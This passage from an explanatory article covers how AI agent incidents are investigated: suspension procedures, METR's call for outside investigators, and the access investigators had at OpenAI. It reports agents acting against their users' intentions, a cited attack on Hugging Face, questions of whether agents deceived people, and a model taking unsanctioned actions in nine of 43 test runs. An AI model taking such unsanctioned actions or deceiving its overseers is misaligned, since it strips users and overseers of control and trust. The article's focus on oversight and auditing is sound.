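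A smaller firm can adopt the useful parts of OpenAI's system without copying all of it. It could name one person on each shift who may suspend any agent, write down which events require suspension, and require someone outside the agent's team to approve a restart. For the document agent, one such event could be any email to a new outside address without a matching grant. The firm should also test the process outside office hours, when the person with permission to stop an agent may be hard to reach.

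### The case for independent investigations

Companies that investigate their own agents have the best access to the evidence, but they also have a reason to describe the results favorably. METR wants AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Ideally, outsiders would lead those investigations, or at least review them closely.

According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July 2026 that investigators establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed and whether they tried to deceive people. Investigators would also look for causes in the models' training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR had recently documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so it does not regard the Hugging Face attack as an isolated case.

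Wijk and colleagues got some of the access that METR considers necessary for a full investigation:

| METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
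| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI |

The investigators' lack of access to the model was a serious limitation, because they could not test whether the agents would have behaved differently under other conditions. OpenAI had moved the model to restricted storage to contain the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This hindered the investigation, much as shutting down an agent does. A later investigation could in principle run the stored model in a secure setting.

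The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's response, so the investigators did not assess why staff left the evaluation running on 27 June or whether the new rules would prevent a repeat. These questions matter most to other security teams, and for now the answers come mainly from OpenAI.

Some objections to giving outsiders more control are reasonable. A company may have to reveal trade secrets and customers' data, and its staff may have to answer questions while still repairing systems. Strict requirements could also make companies less willing to disclose incidents. A short first investigation, followed by a longer one after the emergency, would reduce these problems. METR accepts that narrower early investigations could give the public basic facts sooner.

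There is still a strong case for outside scrutiny, which has already improved the evidence. OpenAI provided a broader set of transcripts after the investigators complained about gaps, and Anthropic found its fourth case while preparing records for METR. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said that policymakers need reliable facts about how AI systems have behaved. Companies' own reports can supply many of those facts, but outsiders are more likely to ask for records that a company did not think to include.

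Access may be improving. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR researchers use its internal systems much as employees do. For another incident that month, Anthropic published its own assessment alongside an independent report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

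Most firms will never need an investigation on this scale. For a single misdirected email, an internal auditor who did not configure the agent or handle the response may be independent enough. The auditor should be able to request any relevant record, including the responders' notes, and should choose which records to examine rather than rely on a selection by the team under review.
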